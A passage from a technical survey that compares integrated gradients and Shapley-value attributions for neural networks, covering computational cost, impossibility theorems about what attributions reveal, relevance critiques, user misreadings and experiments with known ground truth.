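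In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove the numerical integration error by changing the network. They study graph networks, which take nodes and links as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each block of their network uses the function $z + \theta z^2$ in place of ReLU. A block can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ blocks the output has degree at most $2^L$, and its slope along the straight path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard integration rule, integrates this slope exactly with only $2^{L-1}$ points.

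Four blocks therefore need eight gradient calls, but the number doubles with every added block, so ten blocks would need 512. In the experiments, the completeness gap fell to ordinary rounding error. The polynomial networks were less accurate than standard ones on four of five datasets, by at most 0.9 percentage points, and slightly more accurate on the fifth. The guarantee covers IG, not Baseline Shapley, and applies only to scores before the final conversion into probabilities.

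### Where cost still favors path methods

For attributions to thousands of separate pixels, the computation required is still a strong reason to prefer IG, provided the network has useful gradients. None of the general approximations to Shapley values is both fast and reliable at that scale. Sampling and regression need too many network evaluations, DeepSHAP's attributions depend on how the network's calculations are arranged, and a trained explainer saves computation only after thousands of explanations.

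Path methods have a much weaker computational advantage over Shapley values when there are only a few dozen features. A lender with 20 features, or a radiologist who needs attributions for only 16 regions of a scan, can get good Shapley estimates from a few thousand calls to the model, and sometimes exact values. Some path methods also now require more computation. Reveal-IG, for example, takes 500 gradient calculations per explanation.

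IG takes little compute, but that does not make it a substitute for Shapley values where the two disagree. On the shallow-water model, IG needed only 50 steps along the diagonal, but it did not measure the effect of switching grid points on and off, as Shapley values do.

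## What a user can infer from an attribution

Users still have to interpret an attribution, even when it is calculated exactly. A loan applicant can be wrong to assume that the feature with the largest share has the most influence, that raising a feature with a positive share would improve the score, or that a feature with a share of zero doesn't matter. Switching from Shapley values to integrated gradients (IG) seldom prevents these mistakes.

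### Larger shares and influence

A larger share does not necessarily mean more influence. Kumar and colleagues criticize additivity using a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. For this model, marginal Shapley and IG with a zero baseline both give every feature the same share, regardless of its value.

Equal shares are defensible here because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, and raising any factor by 1% raises the product by 1%. The features differ only in how much the product changes when each feature changes by the same absolute amount.

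One feature can have a larger attribution than another even though a small change to it affects the output less. Let $f = x_1x_2 + x_1$ at $(10, 0.1)$, where the output is 11. With a zero baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 10.5 to the first feature and 0.5 to the second. But raising the first feature by 0.01 adds 0.011 to the output, while raising the second by the same amount adds 0.1, about nine times as much. The attributions rank the features correctly by the effect of setting each to zero, which lowers the output by 11 for the first and 1 for the second, but not by the effect of small adjustments.

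The equal split of a product also depends on the zero averages. If both features of $x_1x_2$ average 1 instead, marginal Shapley at $(10, 0.1)$ gives 4.95 and $-4.95$, as does IG with the baseline $(1,1)$. Zero averages are common because engineers often center their features, but a feature's average doesn't show how the network uses it.

### Positive shares and the direction of an effect

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to change features to get a better score. The sign of a feature's attribution can give the wrong direction for that change, even for a linear model. If $f = 2x$, the baseline is 0 and $x = -1$, the attribution is $-2$, although raising $x$ raises the output. The attribution is negative because it describes the move from the baseline down to the actual value. Dividing it by $x$ minus the baseline gives the correct slope of 2.

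The correction doesn't help with curved functions. Kumar and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

where $x$ has a standard normal distribution in the data. The average output is 0 and $f(1) = 2$, so a person with $x = 1$ gets a Shapley value of 2. IG with a baseline of 0 gives 1, because $f(0) = 1$. Both shares are positive, and $x$ is above the baseline, so this person might expect a higher $x$ to bring a higher score. But the function peaks at $x = 1$, and any move lowers the score. No other method that satisfies completeness would do better, because completeness alone determines the share when there is only one feature.

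Kumar and colleagues point out that even when the baseline is someone who got the desired result, a Shapley value may not match the effect of any one change, because it averages over many. Suppose a lender's score is $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a job, $x_2$ is 1 if they have savings, and each is 0 otherwise. If the baseline is an accepted applicant with a job and savings, both methods give each feature $-1/2$ for a rejected applicant with neither. The rejected applicant might conclude that getting a job would take them halfway to approval, but their score would stay at 0 until they had savings too.

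### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are unavoidable without further knowledge of the model. In the theorem, a user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the other features stay fixed. The user must choose between two possibilities, for example that the output rises or that it falls, after seeing only the attribution. The user may apply any rule, including a randomized one.

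Two numbers measure the quality of the rule. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly recognizes the first behavior, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Its sensitivity is the same for the second behavior. Ideally both would be 1. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

and a user who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin already gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$.

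The theorem makes assumptions about the attribution method, the baseline and the model. The method must satisfy completeness and a weak form of linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley and IG qualify. Guided IG violates full linearity but still qualifies, because the order in which features move doesn't affect their attributions in such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional Shapley to future work, since it would need a different proof.

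The baseline, or some of the baselines if there are many, must differ from the input by more than $\delta$ in feature $j$. Finally, the possible models must include functions that behave in each of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and $\delta = 0.2$, and consider three functions:

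- $f(x) = x$, which rises near the input.
- A function that climbs with slope 1.25 until $x = 0.8$ and then stays at 1.
- A function that climbs with slope 1.5 until $x = 0.8$ and then falls with slope 1.

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a share of 1. A user cannot tell from that share whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two ReLU units are enough to build the third function, which equals $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$ for $x \ge 0$.

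The general proof does the same for any local behavior and any share. It gives the function the required behavior within $\delta$ of the input and tilts it farther out until the average output over the baselines gives the desired share. The same local behavior can also come with different shares. For example, a function that rises with slope 1 near the input can get a share of 1, 0 or $-1$, depending on where it starts.

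The plain gradient avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, but it may give no information about larger changes.

Even for very simple models, errors can be common when a user infers the sign of the slope from the sign of the attribution. Take $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The attribution to $x$ is then $a/4 - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which is true of about 31% of the models. For a wider family with higher powers of $x$, the error rate is provably at least a quarter.

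### Experiments with trained networks

A theorem about all possible models does not show how attributions perform on the networks that engineers train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone. The other three were sets of small images, on which the networks had accuracies of 99% (handwritten digits), 90% (clothing) and 80% (CIFAR-10 photographs).

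For each network, they took 20 test inputs and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, in 20 steps. This gave the correct answers to two questions: whether the output was higher on average when the feature rose than when it fell, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample, which tests whether the network is sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions, using 40 different cutoffs.

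In almost every experiment, SHAP and IG did little better than random guessing. Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input). On the image data, every method performed close to random guessing.

Part of this result probably comes from the rule the experiment uses to predict the direction of an effect. The rule depends only on whether a feature's share exceeds a cutoff, not on whether the feature is above or below its baseline. Published studies have used attributions in a similar way, so the test is realistic. But the tabular features had an average of 0, which was also IG's main baseline. Roughly half of the values were therefore below the baseline, and the rule would fail about half the time even for a linear model.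 SHAP has the same problem because its shares are based on the difference between each value and the average.

The results for a second IG baseline fit this explanation. This baseline set every feature to its minimum, so no value could be below it, and IG generally did better, though it was still often close to chance. A user who divided each share by the feature's distance from the baseline might have done better on the tables than these results suggest.

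The explanation doesn't account for IG's failure on images, where pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. But the question is an odd one for images, since few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. The image test was also unfair to SHAP, because the software blanked out groups of pixels while the experimenters changed one pixel at a time.

### How much the worst case matters

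A defender of attributions can reply that the theorem allows any function that a large network could represent, including ones that reverse direction just before the input. Training may rarely produce such functions. If users knew that a network was reasonably smooth, they could infer more from an attribution.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define when an explanation is informative. They compare all the models in some class that give the observed prediction with the subset that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset allows fewer combinations of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Marginal SHAP is informative for sufficiently shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative when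 slopes and curvature are low. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with further information, such as how stable the model is.

For IG, a short calculation shows what kind of information would help. Suppose the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. A feature's share divided by its distance from the baseline is its average slope along the straight line. The slope at the input can differ from this average by at most

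$$\tfrac12\,L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

If the average slope is larger than this in size, its sign is also the sign of the slope at the input.

In the parabola example, $L = 2$. At $x = 0.5$ with a baseline of 0, the share is 0.75 and the average slope is 1.5, so the slope at the input must be between 1 and 2, and raising $x$ slightly is certain to increase the output. At $x = 1$, the average slope is 1, so the slope at the input could be anything from 0 to 2. It is actually 0, so a user cannot infer from the attribution that raising $x$ slightly would increase the output.

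The guaranteed margin is twice as wide for Baseline Shapley because its paths can run through corners of the box far from the input. Neither guarantee applies to an ordinary ReLU network, because its gradient is discontinuous at the kinks. Smoothing the kinks may leave $L$ too large for the guarantees to be useful.

The theorem shows that any confidence in these inferences has to come from something besides the attribution. It doesn't show that attributions of trained networks are random. The experiments give some reason to doubt that ordinary training provides a basis for that confidence, at least for the rules tested.

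### Running the network again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and running the network on inputs chosen to find it out. An applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help need only change the income and run the model once more to see the new score.

They also calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a network is sensitive to a feature at all. Suppose the output is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and either stays the same or changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within $\delta$ of the current value. Such a network needs some room to make the change, so random test points will eventually find it. With $n$ points, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

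$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

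That figure applies when any combination of the ten pixel values might matter. Someone who only wants to know whether the network relies on one watermark can remove it and run the network once more. An attribution is more useful than this kind of direct test to someone who has no specific question yet and wants to know where in a large image to look.

### Zero shares and relevance

The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature the function never depends on gets a share of zero, but not that a feature with a share of zero has no effect. People nevertheless draw that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival.

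Huang and Marques-Silva have long criticized Shapley values, mainly over this inference. They use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features guarantees the prediction if the output stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. Such a set is minimal if no smaller set within it also guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

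One of their examples is a function of three binary features that outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. All eight inputs are equally likely, so the marginal and conditional rules agree. The table gives the average output for each coalition at two inputs.

| Features present | Input $(1,0,1)$, output 0 | Input $(1,1,1)$, output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
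| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | $-1/4,\ -3/8,\ 1/8$ | $0,\ 3/8,\ 1/8$ |

At $(1,0,1)$, the first two features guarantee an output of 0, because the switch selects $x_2$, which is 0. No other minimal set of features guarantees this output, so feature 3 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8.

At $(1,1,1)$, features 1 and 2 guarantee an output of 1, and so do features 2 and 3. All three features are therefore relevant, but feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0. It raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when it joins feature 2, but this is canceled by the drop from 3/4 to 1/2 when it joins feature 3.

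IG has the same problem. It needs a function defined for values between 0 and 1, so we write the switch as $x_1x_2 + (1-x_1)x_3$. With a baseline of zero, the attribution at $(1,0,1)$ is $(-1/2, 0, 1/2)$. Feature 3 is irrelevant at this input but gets 1/2, while feature 2 is relevant and gets zero. At $(1,1,1)$, the attribution is $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$, so feature 1 again gets zero. Averaging IG over all eight possible baselines gives exactly the Shapley values in the table, because the formula is multilinear.

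An irrelevant feature can even have the largest share. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a function of four features that outputs 1 when exactly one of the first three is 0 and the fourth is 1. At $(1,1,1,1)$ the output is 0, and the first three features guarantee this whatever the fourth is. Yet each of the first three gets about $-0.12$, while the fourth gets 0.17. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same problem.

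Huang and Marques-Silva first searched through functions of three or four features and found some in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero share. They then proved that such functions exist for larger numbers of features. Their formula gives a lower bound of 249 such functions among the 65,536 possible with four features. They call this bound loose, so the true number may be much higher. But a user can't infer much from a count of all possible truth tables about how often the problem affects a trained classifier.

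### From truth tables to smooth functions

These examples were open to the objection that they were artificial, because they used only a few discrete outputs and treated class labels as numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) addresses this objection by using models with continuous outputs.

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is $-5$ when $x_2 = 0$ and 3 when $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1,1)$, the first feature alone guarantees the output. The average output is 0 over all four inputs, 1 with $x_1$ fixed at 1, 2 with $x_2$ fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed. The first feature's Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 2) = 0$, and the second feature, which is irrelevant at this input, gets the whole 1.

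Létoffé and colleagues then build a Lipschitz-continuous function of two features between 0 and 2 that has the same averages at $(1,1)$, and therefore the same Shapley values. The output is again 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. They also argue that smoothing the function's kinks can give it any number of derivatives without changing the result. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't make a zero share safe to interpret.

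Whether IG fails on the Lipschitz function depends on the baseline. The function has one formula for each quarter of the square, and the quarters meet at $(1,1)$. In the quarter nearest $(0,0)$, the function is $x_1$. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, IG and Baseline Shapley therefore both give $(1,0)$, which is correct by the standard of relevance. With $(2,2)$ as the baseline, both methods give the irrelevant feature an attribution of 2.

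Expected gradients, which here averages IG over baselines drawn uniformly from the whole square, reproduces the original failure. It gives 0 to the relevant feature and 1 to the irrelevant one, just as marginal Shapley does. The two methods match because every straight line from a baseline to $(1,1)$ stays within one quarter of the square, where the function is multilinear, so IG and Baseline Shapley agree for every baseline.

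These counterexamples are all functions designed to make a point, small logical circuits, or decision trees, not neural networks trained on data. They disprove the general rule that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant, but they don't show how often the rule misleads people who use large networks.

### A value function based on guarantees

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame these failures on SHAP's value function, not on Shapley's formula. They propose replacing the average output with a value function based on the logical definition of an explanation. In its simplest form, this function assigns a coalition 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise.

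For the switch at $(1,0,1)$, only coalitions that contain features 1 and 2 have nonzero value, so the new shares are $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. At $(1,1,1)$ they are $(1/6, 2/3, 1/6)$. A feature now gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. No share can be negative, so effects can no longer cancel.

After this repair, the shares always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the change in the output or distinguish features that raise it from features that lower it. They are also hard to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) studies the complexity of this kind of value function. Huang and Marques-Silva had already noted that, for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values a computer can find efficiently, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would settle that question, so an efficient algorithm for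 it is unlikely to exist.

This definition of relevance may be too strict for image networks. A set of pixels guarantees the label only if no change to the remaining pixels could alter it, including changes that produce meaningless static. Small alterations can fool many networks, so a guarantee may require nearly the whole image, which would make nearly every pixel relevant. Path methods also have no obvious version of this repair, because a guarantee either holds or fails, and IG requires a quantity that changes gradually.

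Critics have also objected that relevance and Shapley values may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero. It adds that the researchers who introduced these values into machine learning promised that features with no influence would have a contribution of zero.

The first part of the reply is a good argument against treating a feature with zero attribution as unimportant, but the second part is weaker. The promise, like the dummy axiom, covers features that have no influence on the model. In the switch, feature 3 does influence the output whenever $x_1 = 0$, and its attribution of 1/8 reflects that possibility. The Shapley value correctly describes a feature's average effect when other features are unknown, but it is a mistake to read it as the feature's effect on this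 input with the other features fixed.

### Explanations as contrasts

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values also fit poorly with what people want from an explanation. They draw on a review by Tim Miller (2019), who found that people usually explain an event by saying why it happened rather than something else.

Marginal Shapley values explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than the average output, but the user may not have expected the average. If a lender approves 70% of applicants, the average output is 0.7, which no applicant ever gets. Choosing a specific baseline, as Merrick and Taly suggest, gives a more natural contrast. IG with a single baseline also does this if the baseline is something the user would think of. Someone who asks why a network classified an image as a wolf is probably comparing the wolf with a dog rather than with a black image.

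People are also selective about causes. In an example that Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. This beetle has both mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature is the better explanation, because the wings would not have grown without it but would have grown with only one of the mutations. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the credit among all three causes.

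The attributions are closer to Lipton's view than that suggests, because they give the temperature the largest share. With a baseline in which all three causes are absent, Baseline Shapley gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. IG gives the same shares if the model is $T(M_1 + M_2 - M_1M_2)$.

A user can't tell from the shares how the causes combine. A model that adds $\tfrac23T + \tfrac16M_1 + \tfrac16M_2$ has the same attribution, though each cause contributes separately. The logical approach captures the difference. The minimal sets that guarantee long wings are the temperature with the first mutation and the temperature with the second, and only the temperature belongs to both.

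### How data scientists read the numbers

Misreadings matter more when users don't know the limits of attributions, and Kumar and colleagues cite several studies that suggest many users don't. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who were using interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants didn't accurately understand what SHAP's output represented, but they still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

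Passi and Jackson (2018) studied a corporate data science team and saw how a list of important features can persuade people to accept a model. Managers judged one model useful because some of its highly weighted features matched their business intuition. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. If people accept a list both when it matches their expectations and when it doesn't, they cannot use it to detect a faulty model.

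Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested SHAP more directly and found no evidence that it helped users judge whether a prediction was correct. Kumar and colleagues cite no comparable study of IG, but IG users see the same kind of list, and its format includes no warning against the same mistakes.

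## Experiments where the right attribution is known

We can't tell whether an attribution is correct from how sensible it looks. If an explanation of a wolf photograph highlights the snow, the method may have failed, or the network may use snow to recognize wolves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct explanation for real data "fundamentally ill-defined", because nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a network has learned.

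Researchers can create the data, and sometimes the network too, so that they know which features matter. They can then check whether the failures that theory predicts for correlated features, unrealistic inputs and interactions occur. The results need careful interpretation, because a trained network may not use the features that matter in the data.

### Correlated features

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, tested what happens when some features cause others. They simulated 100 to 1,000 features with known causal links and trained a lasso model to predict a weighted sum of some of them. They defined the right attribution for each feature as its causal effect, which is how much the model's output changes when the feature moves from its baseline to its actual value and the features it influences respond. These effects need not add up to the total change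 in output, so the researchers compared rankings instead of amounts.

For features at the start of a causal chain, IG and conditional Shapley values both matched the true ranking much less closely than causal Shapley values did. The paper's new method, causal integrated gradients, ranked them almost perfectly. It splits each feature's change along the path into a part explained by its causes and a remainder. For example, if a model outputs $x_2$, which equals half of $x_1$ plus an independent amount, and the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input $(2,3)$, then $x_1$ accounts for 1 unit of the 3-unit rise in $x_2$. The new method therefore attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, while IG attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$.

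Both families therefore showed the predicted failure, but it is a failure to describe the world. IG correctly describes the model, which uses only $x_2$. Michiels and colleagues call their method true to the data and say it isn't meant for debugging a model. They also trained a neural network on simulated gene activity, where they knew which genes drove the simulation. Their method found these genes better than IG and the SHAP variants did, but it was the only method with access to the simulation's causal graph.

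In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, Fluri (2024) varied the strength of the correlations. The target depended on 20 features with random integer coefficients, and a small sigmoid network learned to predict it. The table gives averages over 100 runs, first with correlations of at most 0.3 and then with no limit.

| Measure | IG, weak correlation | IG, strong | Sampled Shapley, weak | Sampled Shapley, strong |
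|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive power | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.223 | 0.146 |
| Infidelity | 0.0035 | 0.0033 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 |
| Sensitivity | 2.8 | 2.9 | 142 | 145 |

Predictive power is the share of the variation in the true coefficients that the average attributions explain. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes slightly at random, and sensitivity measures how much the attributions themselves change.

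Strong correlation between features cut predictive power by about a third for both methods, but infidelity barely changed. Apparently the attributions described the network about as well as before, but the network itself matched the true coefficients less closely. This is plausible, since a network can predict well from any of several correlated features. The network's $R^2$ on new data rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

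The predictive-power scores are low partly because of how Fluri calculated them. The baseline was close to each feature's average, so positive and negative attributions largely cancelled when averaged over the sample. The network also fitted poorly compared with the best possible $R^2$ of about 0.86. Much of the gap in sensitivity between the methods probably comes from sampling random orderings, which gives slightly different Shapley values even when the input stays the same.

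### Features that help without predicting anything

A suppressor variable has no association with the target but helps a model remove noise from other features. For example, background pixels in a photograph can indicate the lighting, which helps a network recognize the object in the foreground.

For example, let $y$ be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, let $x_1$ be $y$ plus symmetric noise, and let $x_2$ be the noise alone. Then $x_2$ is independent of $y$, but the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. If $y = 1$ and the noise is $-1$, the input is $(0,-1)$ and the model outputs 1. With a zero baseline, IG and Baseline Shapley both attribute all of this output to the suppressor, $x_2$. Conditional Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because neither feature alone helps predict $y$ at this input.

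*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives similar results for a two-feature classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists Shapley values, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to images. Networks had to distinguish T shapes from L shapes, or combinations of the two, against various backgrounds. One background was smoothed noise, which correlates the pixels around a shape with those inside it and so creates suppressors. The study tested sixteen attribution methods on three types of network. Popular methods were often no better at finding the shapes than random maps or simple edge detectors. SHAP and IG were among the four methods in the main comparison.

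This is a serious warning for a doctor who expects the highlighted pixels to show diseased tissue. It is weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the network, because a network that uses a suppressor does respond to it. Clark and colleagues stipulate that only features associated with the target count as important, and they acknowledge that a network may use only part of a shape.

### A network with hand-set weights

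In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the network's weights themselves, so they knew which parts of the input it used. They first showed why designing the data is not enough to know this. A network they trained on images with relevant objects both in the center and at the edge reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

Their hand-built network identifies which of several colors covers the most pixels. It detects exact colors, using ReLU units to recognize whole-number brightness values. The function

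$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

is 0 up to $i$ and 1 from $i+1$ onward. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ therefore gives 1 at brightness $N$ and 0 at every other whole number. Later layers count the pixels of each color. Every pixel of a listed color matters equally, either for or against a given answer, and the background doesn't matter. To imitate a trained network's erratic behavior on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added channels that disturb the count whenever a color outside the designed set appears.

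A method passed if its F1 score reached 0.5. This score is high only if most of the credit falls on relevant pixels and most relevant pixels get credit. DeepSHAP passed when the test ignored signs but failed when it scored positive or negative credit separately. It even gave opposite signs to nearby pixels of similar color. If each whole pixel were a player and the background color were the baseline, exact Baseline Shapley values would give identical pixels equal credit, because the pixels would be interchangeable and Shapley values satisfy symmetry. The sign errors are therefore evidence against DeepSHAP's layer-by-layer approximation more than against Shapley values.

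IG passed when its baseline was the true background color, a dark gray, and failed when the baseline was black. Part of this improvement is automatic, because IG assigns zero attribution to background pixels that equal their baseline. Ordinary photographs have no single true background color to use as a baseline.

The objection about unrealistic inputs, usually raised against Baseline Shapley, applies to IG here. IG's straight path from gray to orange runs through colors that the network was never designed to handle, whereas Baseline Shapley's hybrids of whole pixels contain only familiar colors. IG still passed when given the right baseline. Zhang and colleagues didn't test exact Baseline Shapley, so their results don't compare the two methods directly.

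The unfamiliar colors did more damage to a common test of attributions, which inserts pixels in order of importance and measures the output. The correlation between this test's ranking of methods and the true ranking was 0.42 without the disturbing channels and 0.02 with them.

Networks with hand-set weights don't fully resemble trained ones, so although failing the test shows that a method can be wrong, passing it doesn't show that the method will work elsewhere.

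### Where the data run out

In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) tested how much attributions depend on a model's behavior far from its training data. They trained an ensemble of decision trees, rather than a neural network, to separate two classes using 600 points clustered along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. They then explained 20 points on that diagonal using marginal Shapley values and Generalized Integrated Gradients, a version of IG that can handle the jumps in a tree's output. Both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit.

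They then retrained the model with extra points spread evenly over the square, keeping the same baselines and inputs to explain. With 100 extra points, marginal Shapley gave feature 1 more than twice as much credit as feature 2 in some cases, and with 200 the ratio reached about 6. The straight-path attributions changed much less. Ward and colleagues, whose company developed the straight-path method, recommend it when no other path has a clear justification.

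The experiment confirms that Shapley values depend on regions with little data. But it has no right answer to compare with, and the stable attributions are not necessarily the better ones. The simulation's true probability of the second class is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Bigl(8\bigl[x_1 + x_2 - 1 + (4x_1 - 2)^{11}\bigr]\Bigr),$$

which is almost exactly 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and almost exactly 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. For this function, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, Baseline Shapley gives all the credit to feature 1, while IG gives each feature about half. So as the model learned what happens away from the diagonal, the Shapley values were moving toward their correct values. The equal split at the start came from the model's guesses about the empty corners.

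Murphy and Shrestha used functions of two features to find an artifact in each family of methods. IG responded to a distant bump on its path, as described earlier. On a function made of circular rings, which favors no direction, SHAP's attributions contained patterns aligned with the two axes. These patterns weakened when each feature switched on in several steps instead of one. Murphy and Shrestha present these tests as diagnostics, not benchmarks, and the tests don't show how often either artifact affects a trained network.

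### Trained networks on tabular data

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared attribution methods on networks trained with 20 features, most of them pure noise. Each example's class was the one of three with the highest score after adding random noise. The scores were weighted sums of features in the first task, included squares and periodic functions in the second, and consisted of single features and products of features in the third. The table shows how well each method ranked the features and how much credit it gave to irrelevant features.

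| Task | SHAP: rank correlation | IG: rank correlation | SHAP: credit to irrelevant features | IG: credit to irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.642 | 0.559 | 16% | 25% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.511 | 0.403 | 41% | 45% |
| Interaction | 0.466 | 0.432 | 50% | 53% |

SHAP did better in every row, but this doesn't show that Shapley values are better than path methods. The SHAP software used 200 background examples, while IG used only the average example as its baseline. The two methods agree on a linear function, so the gap in the first row must come from something else, such as the baselines, the software's approximation or curvature in the trained network.

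The credit given to irrelevant features may also be partly accurate. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted their noisy training labels perfectly but scored only about 85% on new data. A network that has memorized random labels may well have used irrelevant features to do it. (The paper's own method, which filters out directions in which the network's gradients seldom point, had the best rank correlation on all three tasks.)

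A zero baseline can be a poor choice when most feature values are zero, because IG then gives the zero-valued features no credit. A common alternative for tabular data is the average example. About 87% of the feature values in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) are zero, and the paper uses the average of 100 training examples as the IG baseline.

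In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) examined how the choice of baseline affects attributions. In their simulations, each of 12 features contributed separately to the outcome. They trained 200 networks per setting and measured how closely each feature's attributions tracked its true contributions across 1,000 test examples. IG did well with the average example as its baseline, almost matching methods that use many baselines. With a zero baseline, it did worse when the features were not centered on zero, especially if their effects were nonlinear.

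Much of the disagreement between methods therefore came from their different baselines. If a feature has a slope of 1 and an average value of 2, its attributions average 2 with a zero baseline and 0 with an average baseline. The two sets of attributions rise and fall together, but ranking features by attribution size can put this feature near the top with one baseline and near the bottom with the other.

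The gap was larger when the task was to pick out the 10 relevant features among 20, with methods that use many baselines doing better than IG with one. Koenen and Wright call the better group Shapley-based, but it includes expected gradients, which is an average of IG attributions. The result therefore supports using many baselines in either family of methods. Their simulations had no correlated features or interactions, so they could not test the cases where IG and Baseline Shapley differ in theory.

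Feng and colleagues did include interactions, and gave both methods the same baseline. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated examples and explained 100 random inputs, with 0.5 as every feature's baseline and values between $-1$ and 2. As mentioned earlier, training introduced only small differences on an additive function. The other function was

$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5,x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7+x_8|.$$

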